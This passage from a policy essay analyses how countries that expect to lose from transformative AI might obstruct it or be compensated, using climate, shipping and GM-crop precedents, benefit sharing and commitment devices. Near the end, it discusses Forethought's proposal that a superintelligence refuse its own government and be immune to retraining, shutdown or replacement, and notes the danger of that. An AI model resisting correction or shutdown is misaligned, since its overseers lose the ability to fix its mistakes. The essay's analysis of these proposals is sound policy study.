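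Nobody knows how many years of delay the oil exporters gained. Governments adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and the Paris text included the 1.5°C target that Saudi Arabia had resisted. Many decisions were weaker or later than most governments wanted, but American domestic politics was part of the reason. The United States never ratified Kyoto and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. After the 2025 conference in Brazil, the climate scientist Michael Mann wrote in Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* that the United States had joined Russia and Saudi Arabia in using the consensus rule to block progress.

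The climate talks also had limited power over the technology that threatens oil. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, largely because Chinese factories made so many of them, which they could do without an agreement at the talks.

AI differs from climate in what happens if governments fail to agree. Without a climate treaty, the world goes on burning oil, which suits Saudi Arabia, but if there is no AI treaty, laboratories go on building more capable systems, which is what an expected loser fears. A country with a veto over an AI agreement could use it only to prevent a slowdown. States that want AI to slow down are in much the same position as the small islands in the climate talks, which need nearly everyone's agreement, and the United States could easily block that agreement as Saudi Arabia does on climate.

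### The postponed shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can decide by vote. In April 2025 its members approved a plan to cut emissions from ships, which produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. According to the IMO (2025), the plan combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions. Ships that missed their targets would have bought credits, and the money would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping. The plan still needed formal adoption at a special session in October.

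Countries that sell oil were among the likely losers from the Net-Zero Framework, the IMO's plan to cut shipping emissions. The United States objected to the cost for its consumers and threatened sanctions against countries that approved the plan, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*. On the last day of the session, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. A copy of that report on the freight company Kuehne+Nagel's website adds that China voted for the delay and 21 countries abstained, including Greece and Cyprus.

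Four countries could have defeated the motion by changing sides. Some of the 57 had supported the plan in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). American pressure may therefore have decided the result, though nobody has shown which votes it changed. The plan's supporters also had reason to fear a narrow victory. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing. A few countries register a large share of the world's ships.

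The plan was still largely intact in early September 2026, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. But in November a working group failed to agree on a text, and several delegations argued that the underlying treaty did not permit compulsory payments, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. The IMO then dropped the special session planned for the postponed vote. Its environment committee ended its meeting on 4 December with a three-page outline of a replacement.

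The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames the delay on a handful of countries, since most supported the core of the original plan. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) says the United States led the opposition with Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, and reportedly threatened sanctions again. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would make it harder to get countries to work on the detailed rules afterwards.

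*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that under the outline, ships would have to comply from the start of 2030, two years later than originally planned. The opponents also got weaker terms. The outline begins with one set of emissions targets instead of two and leaves the numbers open. It would also let shipowners who miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) attributes this idea to a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and even the weaker version may not get enough votes.

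A one-year adjournment therefore led to at least two years of delay and a new negotiation over the contents. Delay affects this technology more than it affected solar panels, because a ship lasts for decades and an owner choosing an engine today has to guess what fuel rules will apply in 2040. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, says its members need certainty before they invest billions in ships that run on new fuels. Some owners are not waiting. Gao reports that many orders are for ships that can burn two kinds of fuel. But biofuels made up only 1.2 percent of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025.

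At the IMO, the expected losers had the support of the United States, the world's most powerful state, and its threats of sanctions and tariffs helped them. A country trying to slow American AI would face the same threats.

### Modified crops in Europe and Zambia

Genetic modification lets plant breeders add a gene from another organism, such as a gene that makes maize poisonous to certain insects. American farmers adopted the modified seeds quickly from 1996. The European Union approved several by October 1998, then no more until May 2004.

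Nobody could sell or plant a new genetically modified crop in the EU without approval, which normally required a large majority of the member states' votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would oppose all new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing where it came from. They held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block the required majority. The European Commission could have approved crops anyway but chose not to. No law established the resulting moratorium, and the EU later denied there had been one.

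The official reason was safety. Many Europeans had lost confidence in food regulators after the British government admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Scientists also still disagreed about whether modified crops would breed with wild plants.

Consumers' objections went beyond safety. Some people disliked the idea of genetically modifying food or distrusted the companies that sold the seeds, and by 1999 large supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. Labels could address these objections, unlike laboratory tests, because they let people avoid the food.

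The role of trade is less clear. American farm groups estimated that they were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales to Europe, so European growers had less competition. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in 2003 that American farmers gained more from the technology than European farmers did, which gave European farmers a reason to want it kept out. But the moratorium also hurt European seed companies, such as Syngenta. The EU kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed, which is consistent with either protecting farmers or responding to voters, since it had approved the soybeans in 1996 and its farmers grew few. Trade probably made the moratorium easier to maintain, but the five governments' demand for labels looks like a response to their voters.

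The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, in case DS291, and Canada and Argentina brought similar cases. In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the EU had imposed a general moratorium on approving genetically modified products, and that this had caused "undue delay" under the EU's own procedures for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also ruled against six member states that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based the bans on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether modified food was safe, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval.

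The ruling changed little because the EU had resumed approvals two years earlier. Most of these approvals allowed companies to import crops for food and feed, while planting remained rare outside Spain and Portugal. A 2015 law let member states ban planting without giving a safety reason, and more than half of them did so in all or part of their territory. The moratorium lasted about five and a half years, but resistance to planting has lasted more than twenty-five years in much of Europe.

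Despite the moratorium, the area planted with modified crops worldwide rose from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. But in 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat that was close to market, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Argentina became the first country to allow commercial planting of modified wheat, but its government withheld final permission until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to accept imports. Farmers could not buy the seed freely until 2022.

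Importers had this power over wheat because grain from many farms goes into the same silos and ships. If a few American farmers had grown modified wheat, a European miller might have refused all American wheat. AI models do not mix, so a company can offer a model in the United States and withhold it from Europe, as Meta did in 2024, without risking its other European sales. A European refusal would therefore do less to discourage development in America.

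Zambia had no such influence abroad. A drought in 2002 left between two and three million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa's government refused it in August, sent scientists abroad to study the question, and confirmed its refusal in October. The World Health Organization and two UN food agencies considered the maize unlikely to harm human health.

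The government replied that Zambians eat maize at almost every meal, so the experience of Americans, who eat much less of it, was a poor guide. It also worried that farmers would plant the grain, that the modified plants would crossbreed with local varieties, and that European customers might then reject Zambian produce. Grinding the maize would have prevented planting, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted it in that form. Zambia refused even ground maize for its own citizens, which suggests that health fears mattered at least as much as exports.

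Zambia was lucky that the refusal did not do more harm. The World Food Programme found other supplies, and the 2003 harvest was good. The refusal did not delay the technology outside Zambia, and it resembled a ban on AI at home much more than an attempt to obstruct AI abroad. But it shows how the preferences of a large market can affect the choices of a much poorer country. If the EU refused a kind of AI in the products it buys, a country that exports software to Europe might avoid that AI too.

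### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside frontier AI.

| Case | Objectors' veto | Could the other side go ahead alone? | Speed of the technology | Compensation for losers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | None over countries outside the treaty | Yes | Very slow; not commercial by 2025 | A fund, promised in 1994 | None clearly due to the limits |
| UN climate talks | Strong but not absolute | Yes for clean energy, no for a treaty | Decades | Demanded but not paid | Real, but of unknown length |
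| Shipping rules | None, but a majority voted to postpone | Only through regional rules | Slow; ships last for decades | None for lost oil sales | At least two years |
| Modified crops, EU | Strong within the EU | Yes outside Europe, except for wheat | About ten years for a new seed | None | Over five years for approvals |
| Modified maize, Zambia | Complete, within Zambia | Yes | The same | Other food aid | None abroad |
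| Frontier AI | Only over supplies and home markets | Yes, if it keeps its suppliers | Months between models | Possible | Not yet known |

Delay worked best where the objectors only had to withhold something. European governments withheld their votes to approve new seeds, and Saudi Arabia withheld its agreement to a voting rule. The land miners failed because they needed the United States to join a new system and obey it. Expected losers from AI who wanted a treaty would face the same problem. Those who make machines or memory chips are in a better position because they can stop selling products that AI companies need.

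It also helped if a country lost little by obstructing and had powerful allies. Saudi Arabia loses almost nothing by objecting in the climate talks, and at the IMO the United States backed its position with threats. In the earlier calculation, *k* was so small that even a poor chance of success made obstruction worthwhile. A supplier that withheld chips from American companies would lose sales immediately and probably face American retaliation, so it would need a much better chance of success.

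The speed of AI development makes a delay matter more, but also makes it harder for a committee to impose one in time. Two years is a small part of a ship's life, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so a two-year delay would matter much more in AI. However, the EU took more than five years to settle its rules on modified crops, and the IMO has now spent more than a year and a half on a plan that its members had already approved. A committee working at this pace would still be discussing one generation of AI after several newer ones had replaced it. Stopping shipments takes effect faster, provided stocks are low.

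Compensation did not clearly settle any of these disputes. The 1994 agreement that set up the seabed fund also removed the production limits, and the oil exporters did not get the compensation they demanded. Neither case therefore shows what an early, generous offer might have done.

These cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed. They are well known because the objectors organised and left a long public record, and Saudi Arabia was a leading objector in two of them. A fair count would also include countries that lost heavily and could do nothing to prevent it. Before the First World War, Chile supplied most of the world's nitrate for fertiliser and explosives, and taxes on nitrate exports provided around half of its government's revenue. German chemists then learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. Chile could not block the German factories, and Germany could eventually replace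 everything Chile supplied. By the 1930s Chile had lost most of its nitrate market.

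## Compensation, guaranteed access and promises of restraint

If AI makes the world richer overall, the countries that gain could compensate those that lose and still be better off. Obstruction harms both sides, so on this view it is a failure of bargaining, like war in Fearon's model. Economists call this compensation a side payment. It can be money, access to AI or anything else that persuades a losing country to accept the change.

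### What a side payment has to cover

Suppose the leading state and a country that makes chipmaking machines each have an income of 100. AI would raise the leader's income to 300 and lower the supplier's to 70. The supplier can try to obstruct, with a 40 percent chance of stopping the change. The attempt would cost the supplier 5 and the leader 10.

If the supplier obstructs, it expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 − 5 = 77, which is 7 more than it would get by doing nothing. The leader then expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 210, which is 90 less than it would get without obstruction. Any payment between 7 and 90 from the leader to the supplier therefore leaves both countries better off than obstruction would. A payment of 30 would restore the supplier's old income and cost the leader only 15 percent of its gain.

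But a leader that bargained hard would offer just over 7, and the supplier would still be much poorer than before. A country with no means of obstruction would get nothing, however much it lost. Most of the world's poorest countries have little power to obstruct, so they could expect little from such bargains.

### Why the deal can fail

The gains from AI come after the supplier has shipped its machines and can no longer obstruct, so the leader could then break a promise to share them. This is the same commitment problem as before. If the leader promises 30 after the transition, the supplier should accept only if it thinks it has at least a 23 percent chance of being paid. A promise of 60 would lower the required chance to 12 percent, but the leader would also be more tempted to break it. Paying in advance reverses the problem, because the supplier could take the money and obstruct anyway.

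The two sides may also disagree about how much there is to share. Suppose the leader knows whether AI will raise its income to 300 or only to 150, while the supplier thinks the two are equally likely. In the poorer case the leader would pay at most 30. If the supplier can make only one demand, asking for 30 leaves it with 100 for certain. If it asks for 90, the leader pays in the richer case, which leaves the supplier with 160, and they fight in the poorer case, which is worth 77 to the supplier. The average is 118.5, so the supplier asks for 90, even though in the poorer case both countries would prefer a payment of 30 to a fight.

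A royalty of 15 percent of the leader's gain would avoid this. The supplier would get 30 in the richer case and 7.5 in the poorer one, and both are enough to keep it from obstructing. The two governments would have to agree on how to measure the gain, which is hard when AI companies can choose where to report their profits.

Paying one obstructor may also encourage others. Seven payments of 30 would cost the leader more than its entire gain of 200, so to protect its reputation it might refuse even a justified claim. Patell and Guest similarly worry that if the United States found a way to bind itself to political promises, adversaries might press it to accept unreasonable commitments as well as reasonable ones. A fixed formula that paid every country that kept an agreement would remove the reward for threats, but it would also pay many countries that were never going to obstruct.

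### Benefit sharing

Most proposals for compensating those who lose from AI are called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts them into three kinds: sharing the means of building AI, such as chips and training; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the money made from AI.

Governments have promised some of this, on a small scale. In 2024 the American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI. The pledge comes to about 1.5 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries, and private investors put nearly 2,900 times the pledged amount into American AI in 2025. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China lists shared benefits as a principle and promises poorer countries infrastructure and access. Dennis and colleagues see both programmes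 as ways for a leading state to win partners. Neither programme tries to measure a country's losses from AI and compensate for them.

Researchers have suggested larger schemes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes using shared AI resources to attract countries that are not at the frontier into a safety treaty. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, mention the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Like a royalty, this avoids the need to predict how large the gains will be. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, found that global AI governance still had no systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

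*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country where an AI company is based has no exclusive claim to its profits, because workers, data, energy and suppliers in many other countries help to produce them. It lists remedies including royalties, internationally governed funds and withholding taxes, which a country deducts from payments before they leave its territory. Because the buying country collects a withholding tax itself, it doesn't have to trust the leader to send the money. The leader can still retaliate, as Canada found with its digital services tax.

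Sharing could also make a race less attractive. In RAND's model of a race between equal rivals, the winner receives 100 and the loser 40, and accelerating alone gains a country 18 at a shared cost of 10. If the winner had to give the loser 15, the prizes would be 85 and 55, and the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 9, less than the cost. Each country would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same and to pay if it won.

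Dennis and colleagues raise several objections to benefit sharing. It may be unnecessary, since AI companies already sell almost everywhere. In January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states. But those seven included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so commercial sales do not reach some of the countries most able to disrupt AI. The leading country may also use shared benefits to coerce recipients, or cut the benefits off suddenly, which would leave a country that had planned around them worse off than if it had never received them.

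### Technology in exchange for restraint

The leader could also compensate a trailing state by sharing knowledge. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which a trailing state stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

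In each period of the model, two states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and one of these discoveries will turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the loser permanently worse off. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

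In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one, so the pact would last 25 periods on average. Whether the two states keep the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them.

| Gap in discoveries | Trailing state keeps the pact? | Leader keeps the pact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
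| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A state only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three discoveries ahead has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its knowledge. Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its original level, the leader will not share whatever the size of its lead, because it no longer fears defeat enough to trade knowledge for safety.

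The gap matters less if everyday advances in AI bring only small benefits. A state that is far enough behind then drops out of the race by itself.

Sharing technology can work as compensation where money fails. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead until the trailing state can no longer compete, and then it has no reason to go on paying. The trailing state expects this, so it refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the trailing state close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. In the model, money works in some cases where technology does not, but technology has the advantage when ordinary progress is fast and the final breakthrough is far off. By this reasoning, letting a trailing state use AI over the internet is more like paying it cash, since it can use the system without learning how to build one.

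For some parameter values in the model, the pact can work without inspectors. In those cases, a trailing state gains nothing from secret research, because accidents would do too much damage or the breakthrough is too distant.

The precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence had thought capable of building a bomb within ten years, wanted something in return, and the final treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet security guarantees also helped. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

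China's place in the model is unclear. Its best AI systems are close behind American ones, so it might refuse to stop, but its shortage of chips might make Washington feel safe enough not to share. American export controls are currently the opposite of the pact. A country with no frontier laboratories cannot make such a pact, because it has no research to give up.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

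Countries without frontier laboratories can still bargain with what they have. Forethought proposes a plan for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the first stage, they would keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI advances. Their main demand would be to buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

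To get this, they could host data centres for American AI companies, buy large shares in those companies once they are listed, and support American foreign policy. They would also need to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead if the United States refused them access and China offered it.

Forethought's most unusual proposal is for a later point, when governments understand what superintelligence would mean. If the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies' chips and could stop honouring the bargain. The allies should therefore demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal resembles MAIM, except that the United States would consent in advance, and the allies would attack in response to a broken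 promise rather than to progress in AI.

If the United States would gain 10 units of benefit by cutting off its allies and lose 50 if they destroyed the data centres, the switch deters it when it thinks the allies are more than 20 percent likely to use the switch successfully. The United States may not think the chance is that high, because an ally that destroyed the data centres after being cut off would not regain access and would make an enemy of a superpower. The United States could also build other data centres without switches, and a switch that hackers could trigger would endanger everybody.

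The threat to turn to China has similar weaknesses, since the countries making it rely on American troops or parts. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before AI providers find other partners. A reader of Forethought's essay asked whether middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with Washington. The ten-country game suggests that the leader could easily arrange separate deals.

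The second stage is a fallback in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. The allies would first ask for a pause. They would also insist that superintelligence be built to refuse to help any government crush them. The United States could grow as rich as it liked but could not attack other countries or take away their sovereignty.

The main difficulty, which Forethought acknowledges, is that the promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or bomb the data centres where it runs. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might reasonably consider insane. Checking that the promise was binding would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine. Forethought expects any such transfer to be gradual, and it advises the allies to start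 pressing early because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

### Whether a much stronger state can bind itself

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries, above all China, that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. By such an advantage they mean the ability to get its way in every field and to keep that position indefinitely. Fear of this could be enough to provoke an attack, so they present restraint as a way for the United States to protect itself.

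Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty for breaking it that seems severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. Second, a government that makes the promise sincerely may later lose an election, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

Governments usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

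| Kind of cost | When the promising state pays | Example | Does it work in their model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Only if the penalty is very large |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow set rules | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | No |
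| Reducible | Now, but it gets the cost back by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the penalty is very large |

In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China cannot tell which. The United States sends its signal, then China decides whether to attack. If China does not attack, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 30, domination would reduce China's by 300, and an aggressive United States would gain 100 from dominating China.

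Suppose an aggressive government could gain 100 later by using its advantage. China learns nothing about a government's intentions from a sunk cost of 20, because an aggressive government would also pay it to avoid a war and collect the 100 later. A pledge that costs 40 to break also fails, since breaking it still leaves a profit of 60. Once the penalty reaches 100, even an aggressive government keeps its pledge, and China no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. Signals can reveal the government's real intentions only in a special case, where an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused.

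Damage to its reputation alone probably would not be a large enough penalty to make the United States keep its promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gains from it. Other governments would have few ways to punish a United States that no longer needed them.

A second limit is that intentions can change. Even if a restrained government would keep its pledge, China should hold back only if the chance of that government turning aggressive is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, here 30/300, or 10 percent. If each presidential election carries a 10 percent risk of producing an aggressive government that then stays in power, the risk reaches this limit after one election and exceeds it after two, at 19 percent.

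China can tolerate more risk if it is unsure whether the technology can provide a decisive advantage. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it. The overall chance of a US advantage is then 30 percent, and China can tolerate a one-in-three risk that Washington would misuse it. That risk reaches 27 percent after three elections and 34 percent after four, so China could wait through three but not four. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than it first appears. If China expects to catch up, a promise also needs to last only until it does.

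Uncertainty about whether a weapon can work at all is reassuring. But Debs and Monteiro argued that a state may attack if it is unsure whether a rival is secretly building one.

### Pledges, hostages and guarantees

The measures the United States could take soon are fairly modest. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could also give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and the use of force, though the wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm China, which might take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

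Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would create larger penalties for breaking a promise. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This threat seems more believable than Forethought's kill switch, because the host would be acting against machines on its own territory rather than attacking a data centre in the United States. But an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how many it would have to keep abroad for the threat to deter it.

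Penalties could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule could shut down important American systems after an American first strike. The United States would have to be sure that an enemy could not trigger the shutdown with false evidence. Weapons that can fire only after an attack have the same weakness, since each side would look for ways to fool them.

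A *foreclosure guarantee* goes further and makes domination impossible, usually by ensuring that AI systems cannot or will not help with it. Forethought's second stage is one such guarantee. China would have to confirm that every known American system was safe and that no secret ones existed. The guarantee would also have to cover weapons that AI had helped invent, and each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. If they learned to make its behaviour permanent, they could no longer correct their mistakes.

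### Which remedy suits which fear

A country that fears only economic loss has the easier problem, because its losses would probably build up over years and it can survive a broken deal. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. For example, the Netherlands could deliver machines each year in return for a year's access to frontier AI, and either side could stop if the other did. For a country with nothing to withhold, a tax it collects at home is more reliable than a promised transfer. The poorest countries would collect little from such a tax and would still depend on a general fund.

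Payments would do little to reassure a government that fears for its survival, because a rival strong enough to overthrow it could also stop paying. Access to ordinary commercial AI would not help much either if the rival's military had something better. The government needs a penalty that would still hurt the leading country after the balance of power had shifted. Assets held in escrow might provide one, and a technology pact might keep the weaker country close enough to start competing again. For China, both would add to the protection it already gets from nuclear weapons.

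If a government mainly worries that developers will lose control of AI, compensation does not address that worry. A technology pact would reduce the danger somewhat, because fewer states would be racing, but the leader would still be building the system the government fears.

The remedies that would best address a country's fear for its survival are also the furthest from current policy. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up as much sovereignty as these remedies would require. Until that changes, China and Russia have to rely mainly on their own weapons and on the chance that no AI system will ever give its owner enough power to threaten their survival.
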